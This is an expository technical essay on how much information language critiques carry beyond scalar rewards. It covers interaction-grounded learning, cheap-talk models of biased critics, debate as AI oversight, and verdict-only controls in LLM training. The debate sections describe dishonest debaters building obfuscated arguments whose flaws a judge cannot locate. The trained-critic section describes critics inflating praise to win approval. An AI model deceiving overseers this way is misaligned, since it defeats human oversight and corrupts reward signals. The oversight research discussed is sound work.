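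The learner has to find a policy $\pi$, which picks actions, together with a decoder $\psi$, which turns feedback into an estimate of the reward between 0 and 1. It can't simply maximize the decoded reward, because a decoder that outputs 1 for everything would win. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* therefore compares the policy with a bad one, such as random guessing. Write $V(\pi)$ for the true average reward of a policy and $V(\pi, \psi)$ for its average decoded reward. Then

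$$V(\pi, \psi) - V(\pi_{\text{bad}}, \psi) = \left(V(\pi) - V(\pi_{\text{bad}})\right) \Delta_\psi,$$

where $\Delta_\psi = \mathbb{E}[\psi(y) \mid r = 1] - \mathbb{E}[\psi(y) \mid r = 0]$ measures how well the decoder separates success from failure. The learner maximizes the left side, which it can estimate without seeing a reward.

A decoder that outputs 1 for everything now has $\Delta_\psi = 0$ and gains nothing. With ten digits, random guesses are right 10% of the time, so a perfect policy with a perfect decoder scores $(1 - 0.1) \times 1 = 0.9$. A learner that reads the feedback backwards, and so aims for wrong answers, scores only $(0 - 0.1) \times (-1) = 0.1$. The learner can therefore identify the correct reading by its higher score. With two equally likely options, both readings would score 0.5, and the learner couldn't tell approval from disapproval.

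The researchers tried this on handwritten digits. A right guess produced an image of a 1 as feedback, and a wrong guess produced an image of a 0. After 60,000 examples the learner named 82.2% of digits correctly, compared with 85.6% for a learner that saw the rewards themselves. It inferred what the feedback images meant entirely from how they varied with the digit shown and the guess made. The researchers also constructed ten versions of the task. A different digit signals success in each version, but random guessing produces exactly the same mix of feedback images in all ten, so a method that only sorts the images into groups cannot identify the version.

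### The independence assumption

The equation above depends on an assumption about the feedback, which is that it depends on the context and the action only through the reward:

$$x, a \perp y \mid r.$$

Without this, the averages in $\Delta_\psi$ would differ between policies, and a policy could raise its decoded reward without raising its true reward.

This is the statistical condition for text that adds nothing to a reward, $I(\eta^*; O \mid A, R) = 0$, as long as the critic uses the same code (the rule that turns rewards into feedback) whichever hypothesis is true. Someone who knows the reward can then predict the feedback as well as anyone could, so seeing it teaches them nothing more about the task. In the digit experiment, the image of a 0 means "wrong" and does not indicate which digit was right. Feedback such as "No, it was a 7" would break the assumption that the code is the same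 under every hypothesis. The feedback helps the learner work out the code, but a learner that saw the rewards would not need the code.

The assumption is stricter than the statistical condition in that it also rules out feedback that repeats the action. People usually react to what the learner did as well as to how good it was. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* therefore weakens the assumption to $x \perp y \mid a, r$. A comment such as "you said 4, and that's wrong" satisfies this weaker assumption because it contains only the action and the verdict.

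The earlier method fails on such feedback. Suppose the learner must name a number from 1 to 10, and the feedback is the number it named, plus one if it was right (10 becomes 0 and 11 becomes 1). A learner that always answers 1 gets the feedback "1" in 90% of rounds, compared with 10% under random guessing. If its decoder treats "1" as success, its apparent gain is 0.8. The correct policy produces all ten feedback values equally often, as random guessing does, so its apparent gain is 0 with any decoder. The example comes from the 2022 paper, which reports a gain of 0.9 for a slightly different decoder. That decoder's gain is actually 0, but this error doesn't change the conclusion.

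The newer method handles each action separately. It trains one function to predict the reward from the context and another to decode it from the feedback, looking for the pair whose outputs vary together most strongly. Once the action is fixed, only the reward links the context to the feedback, so the shared variation must come from the reward. The method can't tell which reward value is good without a baseline policy that the learner knows to be mostly right or mostly wrong.

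In a simulated brain-imaging task, a person imagines a 7, 8 or 9, and the program displays its guess. The feedback mixes the person's perception of the displayed number with their judgment of it. With 1% noise, the newer method guessed correctly 89.1% of the time and the 2021 method 32.6%, which is no better than chance.

Having to decode the reward still lowers accuracy, even when the feedback includes the reward explicitly. In another test, on 271 classification datasets, the feedback was the pair of action and reward, and the learner had to discover which number was the reward. Its average accuracy was 35.7%, compared with 58.0% for a learner that knew the reward. On 83 larger datasets the gap was smaller, with accuracies of 50.1% and 58.4%.

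Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. The 2022 paper gives the example of feedback that only repeats the context and the action. If these determine the reward, then so does the feedback, and a perfect decoder exists. But the learner already has both, so the feedback can't help it find that decoder.

### Treating the rest as noise

A more recent version turns the independence assumption into something the learner tries to bring about. Hu, Farnia and Leung (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning*, choose the decoder that minimizes

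$$I(Y; X, A \mid R_\psi) - \beta \, I(X, A; R_\psi),$$

where $R_\psi$ is the decoded reward and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The first term penalizes whatever the feedback still reveals about the context and the action once the decoded reward is known. The second term favours a decoded reward that depends on the context and the action, which stops the decoder from following random variation in the feedback.

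They repeated the digit experiment with 10% of the feedback images replaced by digits that depended on the learner's guess. Their method reached 73.6%, although results varied widely between runs, and the 2021 method fell to 21.6%. Without the replacements, the two methods were about equal, at 81.6% and 82.2%.

The penalty makes sense for brain signals and gestures, where most of the variation has nothing to do with teaching. In a critique, the penalty applies to the information that teaches. On the first guess in the 64-solution task, the number of the first wrong step carries 1.06 bits, about nine tenths of which the verdict doesn't provide. A decoder that outputs only 0 or 1 can't preserve this extra information, which counts as a defect under the objective.

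### A learner that writes its own feedback

When feedback really does depend only on the action and the reward, the case for this view is a proof. Suppose that, under every hypothesis $\eta$, the critic draws its text on action $a$ from $g(\cdot \mid a, r_\eta(a))$, where $g$ is a rule that the learner knows. Take any algorithm $L$ that learns from this text. A learner that sees only rewards can run $L$ as follows:

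1. It asks $L$ for an action and takes it.
2. It sees the reward $r$, draws its own text from $g(\cdot \mid a, r)$, and gives that text to $L$ as if it came from the critic.
3. It repeats this in every round.

Let $h_s$ be the actions and texts before round $s$. With real or simulated comments alike, the probability that the first $t$ rounds produce a particular sequence of actions and texts is

$$\prod_{s=0}^{t-1} L(a_s \mid h_s)\; g(o_s \mid a_s, r_\eta(a_s)).$$

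The two learners therefore take the same actions with the same probabilities, and have the same expected rewards and regret. This holds for every hypothesis and any number of rounds, so the best algorithm that learns from rewards does at least as well as the best one that learns from the text. This result extends Blackwell's theorem from a single decision to repeated interaction.

Feedback can be long and still carry no more information than a scalar reward. A critic could write ten pages that paraphrase the learner's answer line by line and end with "this is wrong". A learner that sees only a reward of 0 could write those pages itself, because it already has its own answer.

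If the learner can also recover the reward from the text, it can ignore everything else in the text and run any algorithm designed for rewards. The best achievable regret is then the same with either kind of feedback. Text is reward-equivalent if the reward can be recovered from it and it reveals nothing more about the task once the learner knows the action and its reward.

The learner doesn't need to know exactly which rule the critic follows. If it knows only that the critic follows one of several rules, and any of them could go with any task, it can pick one and simulate it. Its worst-case regret will be no higher than that of the learner with real comments. The argument fails if the rule varies with the task. For instance, if a critic writes "incorrect" about algebra problems and "not quite" about geometry problems, the wording could reveal which kind of problem the learner faces, even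 though both phrases give the same verdict.

The proof also ignores the computing power that simulation takes. It accounts for what the text reveals about the world, but not for the work the text saves its reader. For example, the model that declared a grid impassable couldn't have written its own critique, even though the critique followed from the grid it had been given.

### From comments to a reward function

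The decoders above produce one number for the action just taken. Sumers and colleagues also reduce language to reward, but keep much more of its content. They use regression to fit a reward function to the sentiment each comment expresses about features of the task, so praised features get higher weights.

Suppose a viewer's enjoyment of a film is a weighted sum of ten features, such as pace and violence. A score for one film gives one equation in ten unknown weights, so even without noise it takes ten well-chosen scores to find them all. The comment "I loved the slow pace but hated the violence" gives the signs of two weights at once, and it also helps predict how much the viewer would enjoy other films.

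The result is still a reward, but here the reward is a function that scores every possible action, whereas in interaction-grounded learning it is the score of one action. In the 64-solution task, for example, the feedback "The first mistake is at step 2" on the answer B-C-A means that B is right at step 1 and C is wrong at step 2. A method that attaches sentiment to features can keep both facts, while a decoder that scores the whole answer outputs only a 0.

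Reducing comments to positive or negative sentiment loses the reasons for a judgment. A weighted sum of features also can't represent that a feature is good in one film and bad in another, unless someone adds a feature for the combination. A richer model of the reward could recover some of this information.

### When the critic names the best action

Xu and colleagues reply that feedback can be useful without revealing any reward. They argue that a formulation based only on reward discards information about the best action, and they criticize interaction-grounded learning for treating everything except the reward as a distraction.

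A critic might respond to every recommendation with "film 37 is the best one for this viewer". The remark doesn't reveal how good the recommended film was, or even whether film 37 would score 0.9 or 0.3. But it identifies the best film, so HELiX would stop exploring at once.

An interaction-grounded learner would learn nothing from this feedback because it is always the same. Every decoder would give every film the same value, so no policy would appear better than random guessing. The remark satisfies the independence assumption because it never varies within a task. The simulation argument does not apply because the critic's rule differs from task to task. The critic would name a different film for another viewer, and nobody could work out which one from the reward of a single recommendation.

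Sometimes a decoder can extract a reward from such feedback but still discard most of the information in it. If the critic says "it was a 7", a decoder that also sees the learner's guess can check whether the two match and output 1 or 0. When the guess is wrong, the 0 leaves out the right answer. The 2021 digit experiment gives a rough idea of how much the lost information matters. Its supervised learner, which trained on the correct label for every image, reached 90.6%, five points more than the learner that saw only whether its guesses were right. The two minimized different losses, which may explain part of the gap.

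The reply refutes the claim that useful feedback comes down to the reward of the action taken, but not the broader claim that useful feedback is about the reward function. "Film 37 is the best" rules out every reward function that ranks another film higher, and Xu and colleagues define each hypothesis partly by the rewards it predicts. But accepting the broader claim means accepting most of what defenders of critiques argue for. One comment can rule out many reward functions that a score would not, so even a learner that cares only about reward can lose a lot of useful information when a number replaces the comment.

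## The view that a critique is worth only what its reader can check

The remark "film 37 is the best one for this viewer" settles the learner's choice only if it is true. If the critic earns a commission on film 37, it may make the same remark to every viewer. The comparison of critiques with scores in the 64-solution example also assumed a truthful critic. Without that assumption, the value of a critique depends on what its reader (the learner or an overseer) can check. Economists developed this argument for critics with a motive to mislead, and AI oversight researchers developed it for arguments too long to check.

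### A critic who wants a higher grade

Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, asked how much an informed party can tell a decision maker when their interests differ and lying costs nothing. Economists call such communication cheap talk. Jiang (2025), in *Module 4*, works through the standard example, which fits a critic who grades an answer:

- The answer's quality $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the critic sees it.
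- The critic sends any message it likes, and the reader forms an estimate $y$.
- The reader loses $(y - \theta)^2$, so it wants an accurate estimate. The critic loses $(y - \theta - b)^2$, so it wants an estimate that is too high by $b$. Both know $b$.

Exact reports can't last. Suppose $b = 0.1$ and the reader believes any number it hears. A critic who sees a quality of 0.3 will report 0.4. If the reader learns to subtract 0.1, the critic will report 0.5. The exaggeration stops only when messages are so coarse that sending the next one up would raise the reader's estimate further than the critic wants. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, the critic divides the range of qualities into intervals and reveals only which interval the answer falls in.

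Let the boundaries be $0 = a_0 < a_1 < \dots < a_N = 1$. The reader's best estimate for an interval is its midpoint. A critic whose answer lies exactly on the boundary $a_i$ must be indifferent between the messages on either side, so the estimate it wants, $a_i + b$, is halfway between the two midpoints. This gives

$$a_{i+1} - a_i = (a_i - a_{i-1}) + 4b.$$

Each interval is therefore $4b$ longer than the one below it. Even if the lowest interval is tiny, $N$ intervals need a total length of $4b(1 + 2 + \dots + (N-1)) = 2N(N-1)b$, which must be less than 1.

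For $b = 0.1$, two intervals need a total length of at least 0.4 and three would need 1.2. The total available is 1, so only two messages are possible. Their intervals differ in length by 0.4, which puts the boundary at 0.3. The reader's estimates are 0.15 for "below 0.3" and 0.65 for "above 0.3". A critic who sees 0.3 wants an estimate of 0.4. Both estimates miss that by 0.25, so the critic is indifferent between the messages, as required.

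The table shows the most informative equilibrium for several values of $b$. The last column compares the reader's average squared error with its error when it hears nothing.

| Bias $b$ | Messages | Bits | Error left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 2.55 | 4% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 1.40 | 19% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.88 | 37% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.47 | 73% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 | 100% |

At $b = 0.1$, a critic with an unlimited vocabulary can convey only a poor pass/fail grade. An honest pass/fail grade with the boundary at 0.5 would carry one bit and leave 25% of the error, and an honest numerical score would leave none. So even a long, detailed critique carries less information here than either of these scalar rewards.

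These figures are upper limits. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, points out that every cheap-talk game also has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the critic's words have no connection to the truth and the reader ignores them. Neither side can do better by changing strategy alone, even if their interests are identical. When the critic's interests are directly opposed to the reader's, or the critic always wants the reader to accept, every equilibrium is uninformative. Kono and Kandori (2021), in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found and corrected mistakes in the original proof of the partition result, but the theorem still holds.

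### Biases that do less harm

A bias causes this much damage only when the critic adjusts to its reader. If a critic adds 0.1 to every score regardless of what the reader does with it, a reader who knows this can subtract 0.1 and recover the exact quality. Even a critic that reverses every verdict is fully informative to a reader who knows that it does.

A verdict can carry no information if the reader doesn't know the rule the critic follows. Suppose that half of all answers are right and that the critic is equally likely to be one that always tells the truth or one that always reverses it. After hearing "wrong", the reader still thinks the answer has a 50% chance of being right, so the verdict carries 0 bits about it. If the reader can check one of the judged answers itself, it learns which critic it has, and every later verdict carries a full bit.

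Uncertainty about motives can affect praise and blame differently. Jiang describes a 2003 model by Morgan and Stocken in which stock analysts may or may not share their investors' interests. In that model, investors can believe bad news but not good news, because an analyst who wants to push the stock would also report good news. Similarly, if a critic may be trying to please, its complaints deserve more trust than its praise.

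The result also depends on quality being continuous, which lets the critic exaggerate slightly. Wolitzky considers an example in which quality can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. If $b = 3/16$, a critic who sees 0 gains by claiming 1/4, because the resulting estimate is only 1/16 from the one it wants. But if $b = 0.1$, that claim would leave the estimate 0.15 from the one it wants, and the truth would leave it only 0.1 away, so the critic can report honestly. If the four qualities are equally likely, its messages then carry 2 bits, compared with 0.88 in the continuous case. Quality itself must come in steps for this to work, because a four-point scale for a continuous quality would still leave only two credible messages.

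Text can also cover several subjects, and a critic may have no reason to lie about some of them. Wolitzky gives an example by Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in which a seller has two goods and wants the buyer to take either one. The seller would call any good excellent, so such praise is worthless. But the seller gains nothing by lying about which good is better, and telling the truth about that raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. A critic who wants the reader to accept some draft could likewise be reliable about which draft is better, even if not about how good either one is, and the comparison would then be worth more than the score. But this honesty depends on the critic not caring which draft is accepted, and even a slight preference unrelated to quality could decide what the critic says.

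### Claims that the critic can prove

The results change if the critic can prove what it says. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the study of verifiable disclosure to Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981). In their models the informed party can withhold information but can't lie.

Take a critic who wants the estimate to be as high as possible. Its cheap talk would be worthless. If it can prove the answer's quality, it ends up revealing everything, by a process called unravelling:

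1. Suppose the critic always stays silent. The reader's estimate is then the average quality, 0.5.
2. A critic with an answer above 0.5 does better by proving its quality. Silence now implies a quality below 0.5, and the reader lowers its estimate to 0.25.
3. A critic with an answer above 0.25 now has a reason to speak, and the estimate after silence falls to 0.125.
4. This continues until only the critic with the worst possible answer has nothing to gain by speaking.

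A critic's silence is revealing only if the critic can easily prove its claims and the reader can follow the proof. The reader must also know which way the critic wants to push the estimate, know that the critic has the evidence, and treat silence with suspicion. If the critic has no evidence half the time, its silence may just mean it has none, and a critic with evidence can safely hide any quality below about 0.41.

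Critiques often meet these conditions for faults but not for merits. A single failing input proves that a program has a bug, but no single input proves that it has none. A critic who wants the program rejected will show any bug it finds, so its silence is evidence that the program is correct, to the extent that the critic is good at finding bugs. If the critic wants the program accepted, it can hide a bug, and the reader can't tell whether its silence means that it found nothing. This is a reason to reward critics for finding faults.

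A second critic can help too. Suppose the reader could reasonably take some action that is at least as bad for both critics as any other. Wolitzky explains that the reader can threaten to take that action whenever the two disagree, which makes honest reports from both an equilibrium. But the threat deters a critic only from lying alone. Two copies of one model that share a false belief, or tell the same lie, would agree and so would not trigger it.

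### Errors that nobody can locate

Debate is a proposed way of overseeing AI systems on questions too hard for a human judge. Two models defend different answers, and each tries to expose flaws in the other's argument. The judge then needs to check only the disputed point. The method works only if the honest debater can find the flaw.

Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that this often fails. In their tests with human judges and debaters, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They call these obfuscated arguments. The debater starts from an answer that may be false and picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right, but only about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the claim is true and supports the answer, then repeats this with further claims. If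 the answer is false, some of these claims are probably false too, but the debater need not know which.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a huge number that a quick test shows to be composite, meaning it has smaller factors. The dishonest debater picks a number $X$ and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below $X$ and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't reliably say which without being able to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would work, because a judge could learn that factoring a number is much harder than testing whether it is composite. But for every physics question they had been studying, they thought it was possible to construct obfuscated arguments that a judge couldn't distinguish from honest ones.

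The honest debater can say only that there is a mistake somewhere and that each step has a small chance of containing it. This critique gives the judge no more than a verdict, even though the debater is honest, articulate and right. The judge can't rely on that verdict, because a dishonest debater can make the same complaint about a sound argument.

Spot checks help little when a single error can invalidate an argument. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it. If the conclusion fails only when at least 200 steps are false, the same 20 checks will expose a false conclusion about 99% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate may be trustworthy only for arguments that are small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors. They believe no such argument exists for many important decisions. Experts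 are often justified in being 90% confident of something without being able to write out, in a reasonable time, a case that a layperson could check step by step.

### Estimating where the error might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the critic's task so that it no longer has to find the error. One model, the prover, defends an answer. The other, the estimator, only assigns probabilities:

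1. The prover gives its answer, and the estimator states how likely the main claim is to be true.
2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives a joint probability distribution over which of them are true.
3. The prover bets on whether the estimator's earlier probability was too high or too low. It wins if the new estimates imply a change in that direction, and it wins more for a larger change.
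4. The prover chooses a subclaim to split next, and the process repeats. In the last round, human judgment of one small claim replaces the estimates.

Suppose the main claim requires ten subclaims to be true, and both models know that exactly one is false but not which. The estimator can win without locating the false one, by giving each subclaim a probability of 0.9 and the main claim a probability of 0. To win, the prover must find a subclaim whose probability is badly wrong. Whichever it picks is probably true, so the estimate of 0.9 is off by only 0.1. If the prover obfuscates again in the next round, the error is at most 0.01.

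The estimator's feedback contains no explanation. It consists of probabilities, which give the overseer more information than a single score for the whole argument.

But a dishonest estimator can respond to a sound argument in the same way. It can assign probability 0.9 to each of ten true subclaims, and so be only slightly wrong about each one but completely wrong about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the honest prover's argument to be stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. They give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two thirds of the studies do, $\rho = 4$, however many studies there are. An argument that needs all $q$ of its subclaims, as many mathematical proofs do, has $\rho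 = q$.

The value of $\rho$ determines how practical the method is. With $d$ rounds of splitting, training needs roughly $\rho^d$ debates before it produces a useful signal, compared with $q^d$ if the critic picks subclaims at random. For three rounds with ten subclaims each, random picking needs about 1,000 debates, while the method needs about 64 if $\rho = 4$. The method doesn't reduce the number of debates when a proof needs every subclaim. If the argument is less stable than the protocol assumes, an honest prover may lose, but an honest estimator can still win on average against a dishonest one. The protocol may therefore reject true claims to avoid accepting false ones.

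Besides stability, the guarantee that an honest prover wins requires that the prover can answer every subclaim in its argument correctly. The human judge must also be right about the smallest claims, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human errors to future work. Their results hold on average over questions, so a particular debate can still end with the wrong verdict. The July 2026 version corrects an error in an earlier preprint's main theorem, caused by how that preprint defined stability.

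A larger gap separates the proof from actual training. The theorem shows that a suitable estimator of limited size exists for any given prover. But the procedure that constructs it needs the true answers, so nobody can run it on the questions debate is meant for. The size limit also includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, about a billion for ten subclaims. Whether training finds a good estimator with reasonable resources is an empirical question.

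### Trained critics

The economic model describes quite well the common situation in which developers train a critic on its reader's approval. The critic's words then affect its payoff only by changing what the reader believes. If its reward simply rises with the reader's estimate, it is the critic that always gains from a higher grade, and its cheap talk is worthless in equilibrium. When developers keep training both critic and reader, inflated praise and growing distrust can reinforce each other, as in the example with $b = 0.1$.

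But a trained critic need not play an equilibrium. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (2023) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has any equilibrium in which the reader does better than it could without the critic, which means no known efficient method works in every case. Training could therefore settle on something less informative than the theory allows, or fail to settle at all. However, the hardness result concerns the worst case, so ordinary games may be easier. The paper also gives efficient methods for finding the critic's best equilibrium when the number of possible states is fixed or the reader has only two actions, such as accepting or rejecting an answer.

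A trained critic can also be more informative than it would be in equilibrium. It stops adapting to its reader once training ends, so its developers can measure its bias on answers whose quality they know. They can then correct for that bias on answers they can't check, provided it is the same there. If they later train the critic against a reader that makes this correction, the bias may change again.

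Language models also start from human text, in which words have ordinary meanings. Wolitzky describes a 2008 result by Chen, Kartik and Sobel for cases where there is a tiny chance that the critic is simply honest and the reader simply believes it. If higher qualities also lead to higher reports and higher estimates, only the most informative equilibrium survives in the standard example. This rules out babbling, but a critic with $b = 0.1$ still has only two messages.

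The model also assumes that the reader can't commit in advance to how it will respond. An automated overseer can, because its developers can fix its rule. If, for $b = 0.1$, the overseer commits to accepting the critic's number as it stands, up to a maximum of 0.9, the critic reports exactly 0.1 too much and has no reason to exaggerate further. The overseer is left with about 10% of the error it would have without a critic, compared with 37% when it tries to correct for the exaggeration. The rule requires no checking, but it does require knowing the size of the bias, and the advantage is lost if the developers later train the overseer to correct for the exaggeration.

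## Whether a critique says more than its verdict

Even an honest, checkable critique may add nothing to its verdict. In the task with 64 possible solutions, we can calculate how much information each part of a critique adds, then shrink the task until the parts add none. For real learners, we have to test this with an experiment in which the same learner receives only the verdict.

### Counting bits

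In this task, the guess and the hidden solution completely determine the feedback, so the information the feedback carries about the solution equals its entropy. This is the sum of $p \log_2(1/p)$ over the messages the critic might send, where $p$ is the probability of each message. Before the first guess, all 64 solutions are equally likely.

A verdict is "right" with probability 1/64 and "wrong" with probability 63/64, so it carries

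$$\frac{1}{64}\log_2 64 + \frac{63}{64}\log_2\frac{64}{63} \approx 0.094 + 0.022 \approx 0.12 \text{ bits.}$$

A critic who reports the first mistake goes through the answer from the start and stops at the first wrong step. It always examines step 1. It examines step 2 only if step 1 is right, which has probability 1/4, and step 3 only if both are right, which has probability 1/16. On average it examines $1 + 1/4 + 1/16 = 1.3125$ steps. At each of these the learner finds out whether its choice was right, which is worth

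$$\frac{1}{4}\log_2 4 + \frac{3}{4}\log_2\frac{4}{3} \approx 0.811 \text{ bits.}$$

The number of the first wrong step therefore carries $1.3125 \times 0.811 \approx 1.06$ bits. If the critic also corrects that step, the learner knows the right option at every step the critic examined. Identifying the right option out of four provides 2 bits per step, so the total is $1.3125 \times 2 \approx 2.63$ bits. The full solution provides 2 bits for each of the three steps, or 6 in all.

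### Shrinking the task

The same calculation works for other numbers of steps and options. This table shows how many bits each kind of feedback carries on the first guess.

| Task | Verdict | First wrong step | Step and correction | Full solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps, 4 options | 0.12 | 1.06 | 2.63 | 6 |
| 3 steps, 2 options | 0.54 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 3 |
| 1 step, 4 options | 0.81 | 0.81 | 2 | 2 |
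| 1 step, 2 options | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When each step has only two options, a learner that knows its choice was wrong also knows which choice is right, so a correction adds no information. When there is only one step, the verdict already locates the mistake. A yes-or-no question answered in one step meets both conditions, so the verdict "wrong" gives the learner as much information about the right answer as a full solution would. A longer critique can't help the learner answer that question, but it might help with other questions if the reasons carry over.

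In a large task, the number of possible answers also shrinks as the learner makes progress. If earlier feedback has left only B-D-A and B-D-C, the verdict on either one shows which is correct. Since a verdict carries almost no information when failure is nearly certain, critiques can add the most on problems far beyond the learner's current ability.

### One correct label or several

A one-step task with $k$ options is a classification problem with $k$ labels. With 1,000 equally likely labels, right-or-wrong feedback on the first guess carries about 0.011 bits, compared with 9.97 bits for the correct label. A learner shown the same image repeatedly could guess wrong 999 times if it is told only "wrong", but only once if it is shown the correct label. With two labels, it makes at most one mistake under either kind of feedback.

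Pour and colleagues leave right-or-wrong feedback on its own out of their comparison because it is so weak. An adversary can make the learner fail repeatedly on a single example, and the number of failures depends on how many labels there are. All three kinds of feedback that they do compare include at least one correct label:

- one correct label;
- one correct label, plus whether the learner's own answer was acceptable;
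- the full set of acceptable labels.

If every question has a single correct label, a correction contains the verdict, because the learner can compare its own answer with the label. This no longer holds if several answers are acceptable. A learner that answered 3 can't tell from the comment "2 would have been fine" whether 3 was fine too.

Leaving out the verdict can hurt the learner. In an example with one question and three labels, each of three candidate rules accepts a different pair of labels, and the learner tries to do nearly as well as the best rule. Pour and colleagues prove that if the learner sees only one acceptable label per round, its regret can reach at least a ninth of the number of rounds.

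One way to get this figure is to suppose that, over 900 rounds, an adversary shows each of three labels about 300 times in random order, so the learner gains nothing useful from seeing them. Some label, say 1, must make up at least a third of the learner's answers. Both 2 and 3 are acceptable when the adversary shows either of them, but only 1 is acceptable when it shows 1. If the learner answers 1 in exactly a third of the rounds, it fails in about 200 of the 600 rounds that show 2 or 3 and about 200 of the 300 that show 1, or about 400 in total. The rule "2 and 3 are acceptable" is wrong in only about 300 rounds, so the learner's regret is about 100.

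If the learner is also told whether its own answer was acceptable, its regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{T \log T}$, up to a constant. If it sees the full set, its regret stays below about 1.6 however long the task lasts. The difference disappears if one of the three rules is always right, because the learner can then succeed with at most one mistake under any of the three kinds of feedback. So a verdict can be useful even when the learner is also given a correct answer.

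### The verdict-only control

We can't list a real learner's hypotheses and count bits, but we can give the same learner the same tasks and the same number of attempts, and replace each critique with its verdict. If the learner does as well as it does with the full critiques, the rest of each critique contained nothing it could use.

Comparing critiques with no feedback doesn't show whether a critique says more than its verdict, because the learner might have needed only the verdict. A group that tries again without feedback is still useful, because second attempts sometimes succeed by chance, and without this group those successes would be attributed to the verdict.

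In LLF-Bench, a set of test tasks for learning from language feedback, Cheng and colleagues let experimenters run this control by changing one setting. Experimenters can switch five types of feedback on or off. The examples below apply them to the guess B-C-A when the solution is B-D-A. The last column shows how many of the 64 solutions remain possible after each comment alone.

| Type of feedback | Example | Solutions left |
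|---|---|---|
| The reward, put into words | "Your reward is 0." | 63 |
| What was good about a past action | "B was right at step 1." | 16 |
| What was bad about a past action | "C was wrong at step 2." | 48 |
| What to do next | "Use D at step 2." | 16 |
| What to avoid next | "Don't use A at step 2." | 48 |

Each of the last four comments rules out more solutions than the reward does. But "B was right at step 1" and "Don't use A at step 2" are both consistent with the learner's guess, B-C-A, so a learner that receives only one of them can't tell whether its guess was right.

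By default, LLF-Bench sends every type of feedback that a task supports. Switching off all but the reward gives the verdict-only control. In some tasks the reward carries more information than "right" or "wrong"; in the parking task, for instance, it depends on the car's distance from its space. The benchmark can also choose at random among roughly 4 to 20 phrasings of each type of feedback, which varies the words without changing the meaning.

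### What a bare verdict achieves

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, ran the control with their method, Critique-GRPO. They started with language models that they had already trained on 4,000 mathematics problems using scores alone. For each model they picked out the problems on which all four of its answers were wrong. They then showed the model each wrong answer with one of three critiques and asked it to try again:

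- a bare verdict that the solution is incorrect;
- the same verdict with the correct final answer;
- a step-by-step critique by GPT-4o, a larger model, ending in a verdict.

The table shows the percentage of these problems that the model solved in at least one of its revisions.

| Model | Problems | Verdict | Verdict and answer | Step-by-step critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | about 1,163 | 7.05 | 6.88 | 55.37 |
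| Qwen3-8B-Base | about 687 | 11.21 | 12.23 | 66.96 |
| Qwen3-8B | 150 | 8.67 | 10.67 | 20.00 |

The step-by-step critiques clearly gave these models something the verdict did not. The gap was smallest, at 30 problems against 13, for Qwen3-8B, the only one of the three that already reasoned at length before answering.

The paper also reports success per revision. For Qwen2.5-7B-Base, 36.5% of revisions succeeded after a step-by-step critique and 2.1% after a bare verdict. But the 36.5% counts only answers for which GPT-4o wrote a usable critique, about 60% of the total. Counting the rest as failures lowers the rate to 22%, still about ten times the rate for the verdict. The same adjustment for Qwen3-8B gives 5.3% after a critique and 3.3% after a verdict.

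Even the models' small success with a bare verdict may come only from trying again. If each new attempt has a 2.1% chance of being right, four attempts would solve about 8% of the problems, close to the 7% observed. Zhang and colleagues take the result as a sign that a verdict alone can help a little, but they don't report how often the models succeed when they retry without feedback.

It is harder to explain why the model did about as well with the correct final answer as with the bare verdict. The answer contains far more information, and the grader checked only the final answer, so the model could have passed by copying it. This weakens the inference from the verdict's low score, because a model that barely responds to a one-line critique containing the answer might also have failed to use a one-line verdict. The long critiques may have worked partly because they prompted the model to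 rethink its solution. The sample critique in the paper also gives both the correct method and the final answer, so it is closer to a worked hint than to a comment on the error.

### The control in training

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison during training. In Critique-GRPO, the model answers each problem several times. If every answer is wrong, the model reads critiques and revises its answers. The program then adds some of the revisions to the training data, preferring correct ones, and gives extra weight to good revisions that the model was unlikely to write by itself. The table shows the average percentage accuracy over eight sets of test questions.

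| Training | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores alone (GRPO) | 41.18 | 63.75 |
| Scores alone (a variant, Dr.GRPO) | 42.66 | 64.46 |
| Revisions after a bare verdict | 44.62 | 66.03 |
| Revisions after a verdict and the answer | 45.30 | 66.29 |
| Revisions after a step-by-step critique | 47.08 | 68.26 |

Step-by-step critiques beat the better score-only method by 4.4 points for one model and 3.8 for the other. Bare verdicts beat it by a little under half as much. The program writes the verdict from the score, so the verdict adds no information, and this part of the gain must come from the additional attempts and the way the program selects and weights them.

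The remaining 2.5 and 2.2 points are the best estimate here of how much the text adds beyond its verdict, but they rest on few questions. For Qwen2.5-7B-Base, nearly three quarters of the difference comes from two math contests, where the model trained with full critiques solved three more of 40 problems and two more of 30. On the other six sets, its lead averages only 0.9 points. For Qwen3-8B, the difference is spread over more questions, with leads of 5.1 and 3.5 points on two larger sets.

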